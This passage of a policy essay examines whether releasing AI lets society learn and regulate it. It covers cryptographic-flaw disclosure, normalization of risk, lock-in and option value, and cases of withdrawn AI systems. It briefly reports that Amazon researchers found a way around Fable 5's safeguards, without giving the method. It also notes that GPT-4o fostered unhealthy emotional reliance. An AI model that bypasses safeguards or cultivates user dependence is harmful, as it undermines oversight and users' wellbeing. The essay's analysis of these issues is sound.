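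Two months is enough to patch many flaws in a browser that updates itself, but it is much less useful to a hospital with old equipment, or to a small company that wrote its own software and is outside the program. Epoch AI concluded that if capabilities like these became widely available, organizations would have to patch flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others urged organizations to use this "defenders' window" while it lasted (covered in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

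Anthropic chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested in 2021 that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. With such a board, people outside the company would have chosen the testers, which might also have addressed the skeptics' concerns.

### Evidence that the public cannot check

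Citizens need some evidence that a capability is dangerous to decide how governments should treat it, but the most convincing evidence may also be what an attacker needs. Discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, raised this problem in late 2026.

A few months earlier, publication had been relatively easy. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other applied to a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so attackers gained little from reading about them. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovered secret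 keys. Checking the AES result took more expertise. A computer can verify a proof, but people still have to check that the proven statement means what it is supposed to mean.

By late November, people were speculating that AI companies were hiding results too dangerous to publish. On November 28, the mathematician John Cook (2026) gave a reason to doubt this in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*. Two days later, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, called for older encryption to be replaced faster, starting immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies.

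The government's warnings that day were hard to reconcile. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, but in another it joined two other federal bodies in finding no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged.

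On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. They did not name any affected algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

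There is a good case for withholding the details. Organizations can fix the problem by switching to the new standards, but the switch is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switches to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Until then, naming the weak algorithm would show an adversary where to look. The companies couldn't avoid every hazard, however, because confirming the discoveries revealed that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which may encourage others to search.

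Organizations can act on the warning without the details, since they only need to know which encryption to adopt and by when. But the public has less information for deciding whether companies should look for such weaknesses, or who should control the models that find them. Those decisions depend on how serious the flaws are and how soon someone else could discover them. On both points, the public has to trust two companies and an intelligence agency, all of which have their own interests.

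Sometimes a company can prove that it has an attack without revealing how it works. For example, it could forge a signature on a message that independent cryptographers choose. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser helped invent proofs that reveal only that a claim is true, and cryptographers have studied them since. But a demonstration like this needs a complete attack. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and a forecast like that is much harder to demonstrate.

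### Careful disclosure or slower research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued for caution in disclosing discoveries but against slowing the research that produces them. Goldwasser thinks companies should coordinate with security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time to prepare. But cryptographers trust a system because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and no country or small group of companies can assume that it alone will make a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, though this argument is standard in her field.

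The US government went further than she advised. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to see significant findings first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that this would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two thirds of the American lead.

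Bostrom's paper includes the opposing argument that a country far ahead can weaken its own security by pushing further, because its discoveries leak and rivals then catch up faster than they could have alone. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work. Goldwasser's argument is stronger if rivals would soon make the same discoveries themselves, while the argument for a pause is stronger if theft is their quickest route. Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell which is true.

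Neither approach gives the public much of a role. Goldwasser wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate disclosure, and the NSA would narrow the group further. VandeHei reports that the government and the companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer, months before the public learned of it.

Even Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts an exception here. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" on a podcast, according to Geo News, and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". So he does not expect society to learn about this capability by using it. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the safeguards work, ordinary users will not experience firsthand the ability that caused the alarm.

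## Normalization: when use changes the standard of judgement

According to premise 2 of the experience argument, using AI teaches people what they need to know to judge its rules. But use might also change their judgement without teaching them anything. Suppose a parent objected to AI companions for teenagers in 2023 and no longer objects in 2026. The parent may have learned from good evidence that companions do less harm than expected. Or the objection may have faded as more teenagers got companions. This second kind of change is normalization, in which people come to accept something because they are used to it, not because they have new reasons to accept it.

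Normalization can bring people's feelings into line with the facts. Someone who is afraid of flying may know that it is safe, but lose the fear only after many flights. However, habit can wear down a well-founded fear in the same way.

### Related effects

Familiarity alone can make people like something, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In experiments published in 1968, Robert Zajonc showed participants made-up words and Chinese-style characters up to 25 times each, then asked them to guess how positive the meanings were. They guessed more positive meanings for the items they had seen more often, although they had learned nothing about any of them. Normalization differs from this effect because it concerns what people will tolerate, and people can tolerate things they still dislike.

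Adaptive preferences come from a lack of alternatives. The philosopher Jon Elster described them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Similarly, a bank customer who has been unable to reach a human adviser for years may come to say the chatbot is fine. Elster thought such preferences tend to reverse when the lost option returns, whereas preferences changed by learning usually last.

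The American sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for a process in which an organization repeatedly accepts departures from its own safety standard until they become the standard. The concept is more relevant to AI developers than to users, who rarely have a written standard to depart from.

### How much later approval proves

If people come to approve of an AI product they once opposed, a defender of early release can argue that experience changed their minds and showed that the release was right. That evidence is weaker if people often come to approve of harmful products too.

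As an illustration, suppose the public eventually approves of 90 percent of the releases that do more good than harm and only 10 percent of those that do more harm than good. An observer who thought a release had a 50 percent chance of being beneficial should raise that to 90 percent on learning that the public approves. Now suppose that people get used to most things, so they eventually approve of 75 percent of the harmful releases too. The observer should then raise the estimate only to

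0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.55.

In this second case, the observer learns more from continued disapproval than from approval. When most people get used to most things, lasting opposition is a sign that something is wrong, and here it lowers the estimate from 50 percent to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25), or about 29 percent.

### Three tests

Three questions help to separate learning from normalization:

1. Can people name the new facts that changed their minds?
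2. Do they still react to bad news?
3. Would they endorse the change if they knew what had caused it?

Asking people for their reasons is easy, but people often make up their answers. In an American experiment from the 1970s, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. They praised its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. When someone says a fact changed their mind, researchers therefore also need to check that the fact is true, that the person didn't already know it, and that people who never learned it changed their minds less.

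If people accept a technology because they think it is safe, good evidence that it is dangerous should alarm them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, support for nuclear power fell in many countries that had relied on it for decades, so long use had not made people there indifferent. A weak reaction is harder to interpret, because it may mean that people have stopped caring or that they had already allowed for an occasional accident.

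People who got over a fear of flying would probably be glad even if they knew habit had caused the change. People who no longer mind an app recording their conversations might be less pleased to learn that repetition was the only reason. Habit may also shape people's answers to this test, but researchers could reduce the problem by asking them before a release whether they would want their views to change in this way.

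### Stockholm's congestion charge

In 2006 Stockholm ran a trial of congestion charges, which most residents opposed, and residents were surveyed before, during and after it. Drivers paid to cross a line around the inner city on weekdays between 6:30 and 18:30. *The Stockholm congestion charges* describes a charge of €1 to €2 for each crossing in either direction, depending on the time, with a maximum of €6 a day. The mayor had promised not to introduce road tolls, but the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government.

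The trial ran from January 3 to July 31, 2006, so that people could experience the charge before a referendum on September 17, according to a summary of *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009). Officials switched the charge off before the vote, and it became permanent in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys of how residents would vote on the charge. The support figures below leave out people who didn't know how they would vote.

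| Survey | Would vote yes (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 43 | 11 |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34 | 10 |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53 | 8 |
| December 2007 | 65 | 19 |
| 2010 | 67 | 20 |
| 2011 | 68 | 15 |

The surveys covered slightly different areas and questioned different people each time, but Eliasson found that this made little difference. In the referendum, 53 percent voted to keep the charge.

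The most popular explanation for the rise in support is that people saw real benefits, but this probably explains only some of the rise, not most of it. Traffic across the line fell by about 22 percent and congestion by 30 to 50 percent, more than expected. But the share of residents who believed in the benefits rose only modestly in 2006, and by 2010 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15 to 53 percent.

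Another explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to resist change in any direction. It would make people oppose the charge before the trial and oppose its removal afterward. Support also rose in Gothenburg after that city introduced a charge in 2013, and status quo bias seems to have been the main reason there. It explains the Stockholm referendum less well, because the charge had been off for almost seven weeks when people voted, so someone attached to the status quo should have voted no.

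People may also have resigned themselves to the charge, since they tend to view a road toll more favorably if they think it is inevitable. That could explain some of the rise after the referendum, but it doesn't explain the rise during the trial well, because residents knew then that they could soon vote the charge down.

Eliasson gives more weight to how people classified the charge. Few had a view on charging for road space, so they based one on their views about a subject they did care about, such as taxes or the environment. After the referendum, the parties that had opposed the charge agreed to spend the revenue on a new motorway, and people came to see the charge as an ordinary technical measure. Some of this change was learning, because the vote and the motorway gave drivers new reasons to accept the charge, and feared problems such as overcrowded public transport had not appeared.

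Stockholm's result on the three tests is mixed. New facts about congestion can't explain why people who saw no effect on it changed their minds too. Residents still reacted to bad news, since support fell after the charges went up and were extended to a bypass in 2016. The third test is hard to apply because people can't endorse or reject a change they don't remember, and many had forgotten that their views had changed. In 2006, 29 percent of voters supported the charge and said they had become more positive about it that year. When a 2007 survey asked about the same year, only 13 percent of voters said so.

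The charge was probably a good policy, but the best evidence is the traffic counts, and residents' later approval adds little. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to introduce unpopular policies because voters will like them afterward, and worries that this would excuse all sorts of paternalism. The same question applies to an AI company that expects the public to be grateful later. Stockholm at least set an end date, measured the effects and let people vote while the charge was off, none of which OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT.

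### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a friend or partner. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. About 93 percent of these young people still had at least one strong friendship in person.

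In most countries, companion users were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or low one, although the share who rated it highly ranged from 12 percent in Poland to almost half in Australia. Companion users also reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier.

Gallup's figures come from a single survey, so they can't show whether young people have become more accepting of AI companions. Even repeated surveys of the same people could miss part of the change, because a society can become more accepting without anyone changing their mind, as people who grew up with AI companions replace older people who didn't. A 15-year-old in this survey was about 11 when ChatGPT came out and may never have judged companions by an earlier standard.

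Familiarity can change how people see a chatbot within weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 people who already had AI companions tried a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week they saw it much as they saw their own companion. In *Tailored to you*, people volunteered more information about themselves as they felt closer to a chatbot, though the study could not show that closeness was the cause. Some users became so attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o that they protested when the company withdrew it.

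Users may also fail to notice a downside of AI because they have forgotten what life was like without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (the control group). Few used AI mainly for company, and 84 percent said they used it most often for productivity. Even so, those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than the control group, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

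The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people went back to AI. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.03 during the break and 0.02 afterward), but random assignment makes it much better evidence of cause than Gallup's correlation. A break like this could also test for normalization. If people would accept stricter rules after two weeks without AI, habit probably explains some of their earlier tolerance.

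### Following the same people over time

The closest match to normalization is in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. Its participants became more dependent on AI (from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20), while their positive and negative attitudes both weakened. Only 18 percent became more negative in the last year of the study. Participants seem to have become more indifferent to AI rather than fonder of it. Similarly, the share of people in Stockholm with no view on the congestion charge roughly doubled after the referendum.

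The study gives one reason to doubt that use was the cause. In 2024, researchers had 69 of these people talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day for five weeks, while the other 45 used AI as they normally would. A year later, the two groups' attitudes did not differ detectably. The groups were small, and both used AI, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of longer use.

Other evidence on acceptance is weaker. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent, and acceptance of AI at work rose from 57 to about 70 percent, but views on using it for theses shifted and then reversed. Only 21 people answered the first survey and 23 the last, and they were not all the same people, so a few answers could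 account for the rise in acceptance.

Critics may also drop out of such studies. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes interviews about AI in museums that began with 23 participants in 2023 and had 19 left in 2026. One of the strongest opponents of AI dropped out, which would make the group look more accepting even if nobody had changed their mind. Yearly interviews can also encourage participants to tell a neat story of personal growth.

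### Whether developers and regulators get used to risk

Vaughan's example was the space shuttle Challenger. NASA, the American space agency, both ran the shuttle program and decided whether each flight was safe. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design allowed for no such damage. Engineers studied it and concluded that the ring could survive more damage than that, and NASA kept flying. The damage recurred on later flights, and each safe return made it seem more acceptable. On January 28, 1986, an unusually cold morning, a joint failed on Challenger and all seven crew members died. The night before, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer had argued against launching.

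In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Because each decision looked reasonable compared with the last, nobody noticed how far the standard had moved. The earlier flights were only weak evidence of safety, since 24 flights without a disaster could establish with 95 percent confidence only that the risk was below about 12 percent per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

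AI developers face similar conditions, because they release models in a series and most releases pass without disaster. OpenAI's decision to release Astra after the model reached the company's "critical" threshold resembles what NASA did, but it isn't clearly normalization, because OpenAI gave new safeguards as its reason. The company had also still responded to warning signs by slowing that release and pausing staff access to its long-running model. A company would show clearer signs of normalization if it raised its threshold each time a model crossed it, without learning anything new about the harm.

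Regulators can get used to risk in the same way if they judge each new model only by the risk it adds to what is already on the market. Each model they accept then becomes part of the baseline for the next. They could guard against this by also comparing each new model with the standard they set at the start, which NASA's managers failed to do.

### Evidence that people have not simply got used to AI

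Public concern about AI in the United States has held steady overall since 2023 and risen among young adults, even as use has spread. This suggests that contact with AI isn't enough to make people accept it, although the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 would fit normalization. The drop in worry that Haslberger and colleagues found after half an hour with ChatGPT may therefore have been short-lived.

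Students' views of AI at Ulster University in Northern Ireland became more critical as experience with it grew. In *From Novelty to Normalisation*, Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026) surveyed between 401 and 512 students each year from 2024 to 2026. Students reported more experience with AI text tools over that period, but between 2025 and 2026 their agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also became less convinced that people were using AI in education for good reasons. Most of the students were new each year, so the survey can't show that individuals changed their minds, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity always brings approval.

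Public opinion also still responds to events. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify 230,576 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025. Trust in generative AI stayed only slightly more common than distrust, and both shifted around major model releases. People most often attributed their trust or distrust to their own experience. However, most of the posts came from forums devoted to AI and technology, and a reaction to a new model differs from a reaction to an accident.

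This evidence counts against a general drift toward acceptance, but people can worry about AI as a whole while getting used to particular uses of it. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still ask a chatbot for advice every night without concern. Researchers have to ask about the same specific practices year after year to detect this. Gerard and colleagues did so for the use of AI to mark students' work, and found that trust in it among students and staff was low in 2024 and still low in 2026.

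## Lock-in: whether society can still act on what it learns

Premise 3 of the experience argument is that society turns what people learn from AI into rules while it can still change course. Lock-in, the second half of the Collingridge dilemma, would prevent this by making a choice so hard to reverse that later knowledge no longer changes it. Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on how lock-in arises and how often institutions have managed to withdraw AI systems that turned out badly.

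### Increasing returns to adoption

Much of the theory of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he modeled a choice between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Under these "increasing returns", early chance events can commit an economy to a technology that isn't the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily reverse that commitment.

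In one of his examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. Both payoffs grow with the number of earlier adopters, but B's grows three times as fast. With thirty earlier adopters each, both technologies are worth 13. With a hundred each, B is worth 34 and A is worth 20. The first adopter picks A, which makes A slightly better for the second adopter, who also picks it. Everyone who follows does the same, so nobody adopts B, although a large population would have been better off with it.

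Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that this happens often. They accept that early choices have lasting effects and that some look bad in hindsight. But they count a choice as a market failure only if someone knew, or could have known, of a better and feasible option that society didn't take. If buyers can see that B will be better once enough people use it, they can expect one another to choose it. If only B's owner can see this, the owner can pay the first adopters and recover the money later.

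The critics' main case against lock-in is the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS arrived in the summer of 1977. VHS machines could record for longer, and within months they were outselling Betamax. Economists have not settled the argument. Paul David, who made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in, replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that dependence on past choices is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), still disputed the evidence for lock-in decades after Arthur's model.

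Their objections are convincing against the idea that the world is stuck with one company's chatbot, since most users can switch to a competitor in minutes. The worry about premise 3 is harder for them to answer. They don't count an unforeseeable mistake as a market failure, but early release is supposed to expose such mistakes in time. Their remedy also requires an owner who profits when people move to the better option, and nobody owns the option of using less AI, so nobody will pay people to take it.

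### Investment, lobbying, dependence and weights

Spending can lock in a choice even without increasing returns. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that spending on equipment with only one use is hard to reverse, and that economists often cite fishing fleets as an example. Data centers built for AI are also hard to repurpose, because few other customers need so many specialized chips. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent well over $300 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. Investors, construction workers and towns that collect taxes from data centers have reasons to oppose restrictions on AI, whether or not it is safe.

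Some of this money goes into politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Successful products help pay for such campaigns, so a release can make later rules harder to pass even as it helps the public see why they might be needed.

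Users also learn which instructions work with a model, build routines around its answers and may grow fond of its manner. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, argues that these users have no real alternative, even when other models exist, unless they can carry their established practices over.

These three kinds of lock-in take months or years to develop, but a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights once someone has downloaded them. After that, a government can only punish misuse or pay for defenses.

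### The value of keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how the prospect of learning more should affect an irreversible decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the idea with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later. An owner who waits can learn more before making a choice that can't be undone. Someone who compares only today's best estimates of the two outcomes will therefore undervalue waiting by an amount called the option value.

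The same reasoning applies to releasing a technology. Suppose that a technology is good with probability 0.6, in which case it is worth +10 to society, or bad with probability 0.4, in which case it is worth −20. Committing to it now has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Rejecting it is worth 0, so without more information society should reject it. Now suppose that a public trial costs 1 and reveals the truth. If the technology is good, society keeps it. If it is bad, society withdraws it and loses nothing more. The trial is then worth

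0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5.

This is the experience argument at its most persuasive, because the trial turns a bad bet into a good one. But it assumes that society can withdraw a bad technology. If withdrawal fails with probability *q*, the trial is worth

5 − 0.4 × *q* × 20 = 5 − 8*q*,

which is negative if *q* is above 0.625. If withdrawal is impossible (*q* = 1), the trial is worth −3. That is worse than committing outright, because society pays for a lesson it can't use.

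The result also depends on how likely the technology is to be good. If that probability were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the trial would be worth 8 − 2*q*, which is positive even if withdrawal is impossible. People who are unsure whether AI will turn out well therefore have much more reason to worry about *q* than people who are confident it will.

The example favors early release because it assumes that a trial always reveals whether a technology is bad. Users rarely see uncommon failures and can't easily detect gradual harms. If the trial exposes a bad technology only half the time, the trial is worth 1 − 4*q*, which is negative when *q* is above 0.25.

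Fisher notes that postponing a decision has option value only if the decision-maker learns in the meantime. A company that holds back a model for a year while nobody studies it gains no option value from the delay.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, ask whether people can learn about a project without starting it. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without clearing the forest. The case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing. How much development they need depends on how soon people stop learning from more of it, and a few wells may be enough.

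Suppose researchers could find out whether the technology is good without releasing it, but at a cost of 4 instead of 1 because their work is slower and more expensive. That option is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so it is better than the public trial whenever *q* is above 0.375. Advocates of early release tend to treat AI like the oil field, which fits its social effects better, while opponents tend to treat it like the forest, which fits its security risks better.

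### AI systems that institutions withdrew

Several governments and companies have dropped AI systems after public opposition. In 2017 Toronto announced a plan with a sister company of Google for a "smart city" district, which would have used data from sensors to manage services such as energy, parking and waste. Residents, academics and activists objected to the surveillance, and the company abandoned the project in 2020, although it blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The case is weak evidence that society can reverse AI, because the district was never built. It is better evidence against premise 1, because residents formed and defended a view of the system without living with it.

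In August 2020, after the pandemic had forced schools to cancel exams, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set final grades. It lowered almost 40 percent of the grades that teachers had proposed for students finishing school. Students protested, and the government went back to the teachers' grades four days after publishing the results. The students affected knew at once that they had lost something, they could all trace the loss to the same decision, and a replacement was ready. Few of AI's social effects are as easy to trace or fix.

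Withdrawing a system doesn't repair the damage it has done. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting fraud in childcare benefits contributed to false accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then, some families had spent years in debt.

Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was the quickest of any leading model. Three days after the model's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version of it with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

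A government can therefore get a hosted model switched off within hours, at least when the model launched only three days earlier and few customers depend on it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and calls to officials from Amazon and at least five other companies led to the shutdown, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). So the government was responding to companies rather than to what the public had learned. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and officials had not objected.

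The evidence may not have justified the shutdown either. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, though it had an interest in that result. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests, and it restored access on July 1. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, so it can still act if it learns something worse.

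Schools have gone back and forth on AI. New York City lifted its first ban on ChatGPT in May 2023, after about four months. In September 2026, Education Week reported, the city announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These are the best examples of institutions changing course after long use, since teachers had watched students use chatbots for more than three years. But a school district can only keep AI out of its classrooms. Students can still use it at home, and nobody yet knows how well the bans will hold.

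### GPT-4o and social media

OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed the older model, which by Wu's count had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI let paying customers use GPT-4o again.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 of the protesters' posts. About 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13 percent said the user relied on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many users also resented having no say in the change, which Lai considers a key reason individual complaints became a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters cared about but not how many users agreed.

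OpenAI had a safety reason to prefer GPT-5. According to Wu, it had presented the model as an improvement on GPT-4o in reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". The users who relied on GPT-4o most were probably among the most likely to fight to keep it, so this harmful reliance may have made the model harder to withdraw.

Naito (2025) argues from this episode in *The GPT-4o Shock* that emotional attachment shortens the time companies and regulators have to intervene. Naito examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. The study did not measure anyone's views on regulation, so its claim about regulators is a hypothesis.

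Later events count against a strong version of that hypothesis. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected. On February 13, 2026, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. The figure was low partly because the company had made newer models the default and offered GPT-4o only to paying customers.

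User attachment therefore delayed the withdrawal by six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over a chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, so some of the qualities people were attached to may have carried over to the newer models. GPT-4o remained available to developers through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

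Social media has been much harder to reverse. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but no country barred children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms until Australia did in December 2025. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The app shut down in the US for less than a day in January 2025. President Trump then put off enforcing the law for a year while the parties negotiated a deal. TikTok had about 170 million American users, which made a ban very unpopular with much of the electorate.

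People can also be stuck with a product that many of them would rather not have. In an experiment published in 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. They wanted $59 on average if other students kept using it, but they were willing to pay $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. This comes close to the avoidable mistake that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare, because a better option exists and people know about it, but no one wants to be the first to switch. AI could produce a similar trap at work or in school, where anyone who stops using it while others continue may fall behind.

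### How likely withdrawal is to fail

These cases suggest that *q* depends on the form of release and on how long people have been using the system. They don't give us a failure rate, because nobody has a list of all the AI systems that turned out badly, and newspapers are more likely to report a dramatic withdrawal than a bad system that stays in use.

For a hosted model in its first few weeks, *q* is probably well below 0.625, because the company can switch it off and few people depend on it yet. For published weights, *q* is essentially 1 if the danger is misuse, because criminals can keep their copies. *q* is harder to estimate for a chatbot that people have used for years. If it resembles GPT-4o, a determined company can replace it within months. But OpenAI was replacing one chatbot with another, and withdrawing chatbots altogether would be more like withdrawing social media. Anyone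 who accepts that comparison should put *q* above 0.625.

The worked example assumes that a trial reveals the truth before lock-in sets in, which depends on how long a harm takes to notice. Security problems can appear within days, while *q* is still low, but specialists can often find them without a public release, as Amazon's researchers could have done with early access to Fable 5. Effects on students' reasoning or on loneliness may take years to measure, and *q* rises in the meantime. Premise 3 is therefore weakest for slow social effects, where the case for learning through use is otherwise strongest.

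Society can also make a technology safer without withdrawing it, as seat belts and unleaded petrol did for cars. If rules can remove most of the harm from a chatbot, *q* should measure how often society fails to adopt such rules, and *q* may then be much lower.

### Whether rules followed use

Several governments have passed laws on advanced AI since ChatGPT's launch. These laws support premise 3 only if the public's experience helped produce them, and the evidence for that is mixed.

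The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It treats a model as posing "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on how safety rules affect release, the developer of such a model has to notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it against hackers. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. National governments worked on such rules during 2022 and agreed on a version on December 6, six days after ChatGPT's launch. They had therefore seen the need for rules before ChatGPT was released.

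ChatGPT influenced the EU's AI law. In 2023 the European Parliament added stricter requirements for the kind of model behind it, and negotiators agreed on the final law that December. Legislators were responding to a product that had suddenly become famous, which fits the weak version of the experience argument, that release makes people pay attention. Experts and lobbying shaped the details more than users' experience did. Using ChatGPT could not have shown anyone where to set a threshold of 10^25 calculations, for example. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the law. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on the most capable models, partly to protect European start-ups.

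California's SB 53 has a clearer link to experts. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that much of the AI industry had opposed, and then asked a group of academics and policy specialists for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency. The legislature largely followed it in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model to the public. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and chatbot users had not experienced any such event.

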